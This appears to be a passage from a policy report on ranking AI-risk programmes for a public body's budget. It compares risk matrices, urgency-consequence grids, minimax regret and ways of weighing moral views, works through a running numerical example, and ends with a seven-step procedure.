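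Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were generally much rarer, which is the condition under which his warning applies. The matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. It misranked infections only when the researchers added invented ones to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that officials should use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. The real data were an easy test, however, because blood services had already reduced the worst risks and none of the twelve infections rated higher than medium.

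*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 faults and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. That advice is hard to follow for AI because the probabilities are so uncertain. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text, although they are supposed to be easy to understand.

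A more basic reason for the public body not to base its choice on a matrix is that a matrix shows the size of each risk but not how much a programme would reduce it. A matrix also can't show that one programme reduces several risks, or that many small risks might add up to a large one.

### Rating urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, uses a different grid, which rates risks by urgency and consequences and sets a response for each quadrant. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether it is reversible.

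| | Limited consequences, easy to correct | Widespread consequences, hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response | Safeguards before deployment |
| Less urgent | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

Fraud is urgent, but each case harms relatively few people, so it calls for a rapid response, such as shared reports between platforms and warnings to likely victims. Slow changes to employment or education call for monitoring and ongoing adjustments to training and teaching. For advances that could lead to superintelligence, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

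This grid includes delay and reversibility, which an ordinary matrix leaves out. It also allows for the possibility that different risks may need different kinds of work. But it does not include the probability of a harm that has not happened yet, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-trillion chance could end up in the same quadrant as one with a 1% chance.

The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either scale. It describes the ratings as qualitative comparisons based on public evidence and notes that risks of the same type may belong in different quadrants. A single set of numbers for every country and every use of AI might well be arbitrary.

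Without thresholds, however, officials can disagree about a rating and have no way to settle it. Entrenched surveillance has widespread consequences, but officials may disagree about whether five years is a long or short time in which to intervene. An official who thinks it is long would monitor the problem, while one who thinks it is short would demand safeguards now. In the earlier example about timing, starting the surveillance programme late meant losing 4,000 of the 5,000 lives it could have saved, so the first official's choice could do serious harm. If the body had decided beforehand that anything under six years was short, critics could at least have challenged that threshold.

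The World Internet Conference also does not explain how to combine the parts of each scale. Officials could call fraud more urgent because it is happening now, or loss of control more urgent because the time to prevent it might run out suddenly, while governments will still be able to fight fraud next year. Even if officials agreed on every rating, they would still have to choose between several recommended responses with money for only one programme.

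### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, because he thought Wald's maximin rule was too pessimistic. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker calculates

regret = deaths the best programme would prevent − deaths the chosen programme would prevent

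She then finds each programme's largest regret and chooses the programme for which that figure is smallest.

Suppose the body thinks the chance of losing control is either 1% or 0.1%, and will not say which is more likely.

| Programme | Deaths prevented at 1% | Deaths prevented at 0.1% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 0.1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 950 | 950 | 7,050 | 4,050 | 7,050 |
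| Surveillance | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Loss of control | 8,000 | 800 | 0 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Audit | 6,190 | 2,590 | 1,810 | 2,410 | 2,410 |

The body should choose the audit programme, which is not the best option at either probability but is never very far from it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) offers one way to read the largest regret in the last column, as the most a policymaker could owe if it had to compensate people for choosing wrongly. At $10 million a life, that would be about $24 billion for audits and $42 billion for the loss-of-control programme.

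Climate researchers also use minimax regret when their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 versions of a model and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative, and minimax regret as less so. Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes into account the 4,200 lives that could be lost by choosing the loss-of-control programme.

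Minimax regret does not require a probability for each state of the world, but someone still has to decide which states to include. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that this decision can greatly change the result. They warn against ruling out states without good evidence, and against including so many that the decision-maker ignores existing knowledge.

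If 0.1% stays as the low figure, the rule selects audits only when the high figure is between about 0.93% and 1.6%. It selects surveillance below that range and the loss-of-control programme above it. A body that took its high figure from the AI experts' median of 3% would therefore fund the loss-of-control programme. The body still has to argue about probabilities, but it only has to agree on which ones are credible.

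Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reasons similarly but does not calculate regrets. He considers four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm, and argues that investing in resilience protects a country against uncertainty about which one will happen. His argument also depends on his choice of futures, because resilience would be much less useful if the danger were extinction.

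### How the list of options changes the result

Suppose the body is about to fund the audit programme when it learns that the loss-of-control programme, which it was not going to fund, is no longer available. This changes the largest regrets. At 1%, audits are now the best programme available, so the regret for surveillance falls to 1,190. At 0.1%, the regret for surveillance is still zero. Audits still have a regret of 2,410, so the body should switch to surveillance, even though neither programme has changed.

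Under minimax regret, removing an option that was not the best can change which option is best. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a set of student exercises from the University of Washington, treats this as a violation of Chernoff's condition, which requires the best option to remain the best when another is removed. Ranking by expected harm always meets this condition.

A supporter of the rule could reply that regret is about missed opportunities, and that the body no longer misses one if the programme does not exist. That is reasonable, but it lets whoever writes the list influence the result. An official who wanted audits to win could keep the loss-of-control programme on the list even if nobody could run it.

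She could not change the result by adding an option that is worse than another in every state, because, as Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety*, this leaves all the existing regrets unchanged. In the running example, removing the fraud programme changes nothing, because surveillance prevents more deaths at both probabilities. Adding a bad option can change people's choices, however. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of participants chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the researchers also offered an ugly pen to another group, 46% chose the good one.

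A more serious problem for the audit programme is that the list may omit a better option. Suppose the body could split its money equally between surveillance and loss of control and get half the effect of each programme. It would then prevent 6,500 expected deaths at 1% and 2,900 at 0.1%, which is better than audits in both cases. Spending about 58% on surveillance and the rest on loss of control would give the lowest possible maximum regret, 1,750. Audits are therefore the best option only if the body has to buy whole programmes.

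### Dividing the budget among moral views

People may also disagree about what matters, for example whether future generations count or whether present victims come first. An official who finds several moral views plausible could score each option on each view, multiply each score by her credence in that view (how plausible she finds it), and add up the results for each option. Philosophers call choosing the option with the highest total "maximising expected choiceworthiness".

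Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show how one view can take over the decision. A firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, while the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. A utilitarian view favours the left room because two people is the expected number there, and scores the choices at −1 for left and −2 for right. A duty-based view forbids abandoning a person in plain sight, and scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The robot's designers give the utilitarian view a credence of 99% and the other view only 1%:

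left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, although its designers are almost certain that it should go left.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the chance of losing control is 0.1%, so that surveillance ranks first if only living people count. Suppose also that the official gives 1% credence to a view that counts 1,000 future people for each living person. On that view, the loss-of-control programme prevents about 800,000 losses. This raises its average score to about 8,800, compared with 5,000 for the surveillance programme, so it ranks first because of a view she thinks is very unlikely to be right.

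Szabo and colleagues propose using the credence-weighted median score instead, or leaving out the most extreme scores before averaging. They prove that the median prevents views with very low credence from dominating the result, and it would send the robot left. But the median can ignore stakes that ought to matter. If a view with 51% credence slightly preferred one programme and a view with 49% credence considered that programme a disaster, the median would still favour it.

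The average and the median also require scores on a common scale. Szabo and colleagues assume such a scale exists, but it is hard to know how many points a utilitarian should deduct for a broken duty.

Dividing the budget avoids this problem, because each view gets a share of the money and spends it on its own favourite programme. Suppose the chance of losing control is 0.1%, and the body gives 50% of its budget to expected harm among living people, 40% to present harms and 10% to future generations. The first view funds surveillance, the second fraud and the third loss of control. If the programmes can be scaled down in proportion, they prevent

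2,500 + 380 + 80 = 2,960

expected deaths among living people. Giving the whole budget to surveillance would prevent 5,000, so the division costs 2,040. In return, no view can take more than its share by claiming that more is at stake.

The result depends heavily on who sets the shares. If each view gets an equal share, a view's supporters can gain money by presenting it as two views. Shares based on credence avoid that, but a public body has no single set of credences to use. Szabo and colleagues define a view's credence as how much a society supports it, which would make the shares something like votes, but future generations and people in other countries who are exposed to the same risk cannot vote.

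Small shares of resources may also produce less than a proportional effect. A safety laboratory with a tenth of the resources it needs might discover nothing, whereas a campaign against fraud with a tenth of what it needs could still warn some people.

### Which programme each method puts first

The methods can give different answers even on a very small problem. Gulko and Leung construct one with four options and two states of the world in which four decision rules, including maximin and minimax regret, each select a different option. The table below compares the main methods in the running example, using a 1% chance of losing control unless otherwise noted.

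| Method | Programme ranked first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | Fraud | Severity does not count |
| Maximin | Loss of control | The catastrophe is possible, however unlikely |
| Expected harm | Loss of control | The chance of disaster is above 0.625% |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Loss of control or surveillance | Whether the threshold applies to the whole risk or to the difference a programme makes |
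| Present harms first | Fraud | A death from a present harm counts over 8.4 times as much, and surveillance is not yet a present harm |
| Expected harm, adjusted for incentives | Audit | The chance that companies adopt new safety methods is below about 77% |
| Expected harm, adjusted for delay | Surveillance | The chance of a second budget is above about 79% |
| Risk matrix | No fixed answer | Where the borders between bands lie |
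| Urgency and consequences | None, but a response to each risk | How officials judge urgency without thresholds |
| Minimax regret, 0.1% to 1% | Audit | Which probabilities are credible, and whether the body must buy whole programmes |
| Averaging moral views | Loss of control | The view with the largest stakes has some credence |
| Budget divided among moral views | None, because each view funds its own | Who sets the shares |

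According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theory does not show that any one of expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret is more intelligent than the others. The body therefore has to defend its choice of method. It can make that choice easier to check by recording the same information whichever method it uses.

### A procedure for the public body

1. State the harm. The body should write down who would be hurt, how badly and by when. "Loss of control" could mean the death of everyone or an AI agent that escapes for a weekend, and experts who have different events in mind will give different probabilities. If the body converts stolen savings or lost liberty into deaths, it should publish the conversion rate.

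2. Give a range of probabilities, with a reason for each end of the range. If the same programme ranks first at both ends, the body can stop arguing about the exact figure. Otherwise it should find the point at which the ranking changes and look for evidence about that. It should ask for probabilities on the assumption that nobody funds the programme.

3. Estimate the marginal reduction. This also needs a range, because the people who propose a programme tend to be optimistic about it. The estimate should allow for companies that ignore the results, unless the applicants have already done so.

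4. Check for shared causes. A programme that reduces several risks should get credit for all of them, but two programmes may also do some of the same work. Suppose the body can afford two, and that inspectors would mostly enforce the tests that the loss-of-control programme develops. Working down the ranking, it would buy loss of control and audits. If all 4,000 of the deaths that audits prevent through loss of control overlap with the other programme's 8,000, the pair prevents 10,190. Loss of control and surveillance together would prevent 13,000. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, finds a similar conflict when the effects of programmes are uncertain but correlated. Choosing from the top of a list is then inconsistent with choosing the best set.

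5. Check what delay would lose. For each programme, the body should estimate how much less it would achieve if it started in the next budget, and how likely that budget is to arrive in time.

6. Record who bears the risk, who profits from it and who agreed to it. These facts don't change the expected number of deaths, but they may show that somebody else should pay, such as a developer whose product creates the danger. They can also decide between programmes whose estimates are too close to separate.

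7. Set a review date, and list events that would bring it forward. The World Internet Conference suggests reassessing a routine risk if use of the system expands substantially, if it enters high-impact settings or if similar incidents start to cluster. The body should also write down which new figures would change its mind. If it chose audits by minimax regret with a range of 0.1% to 1%, for example, good evidence that the high figure should be 0.8% would be a reason to move the money to surveillance.
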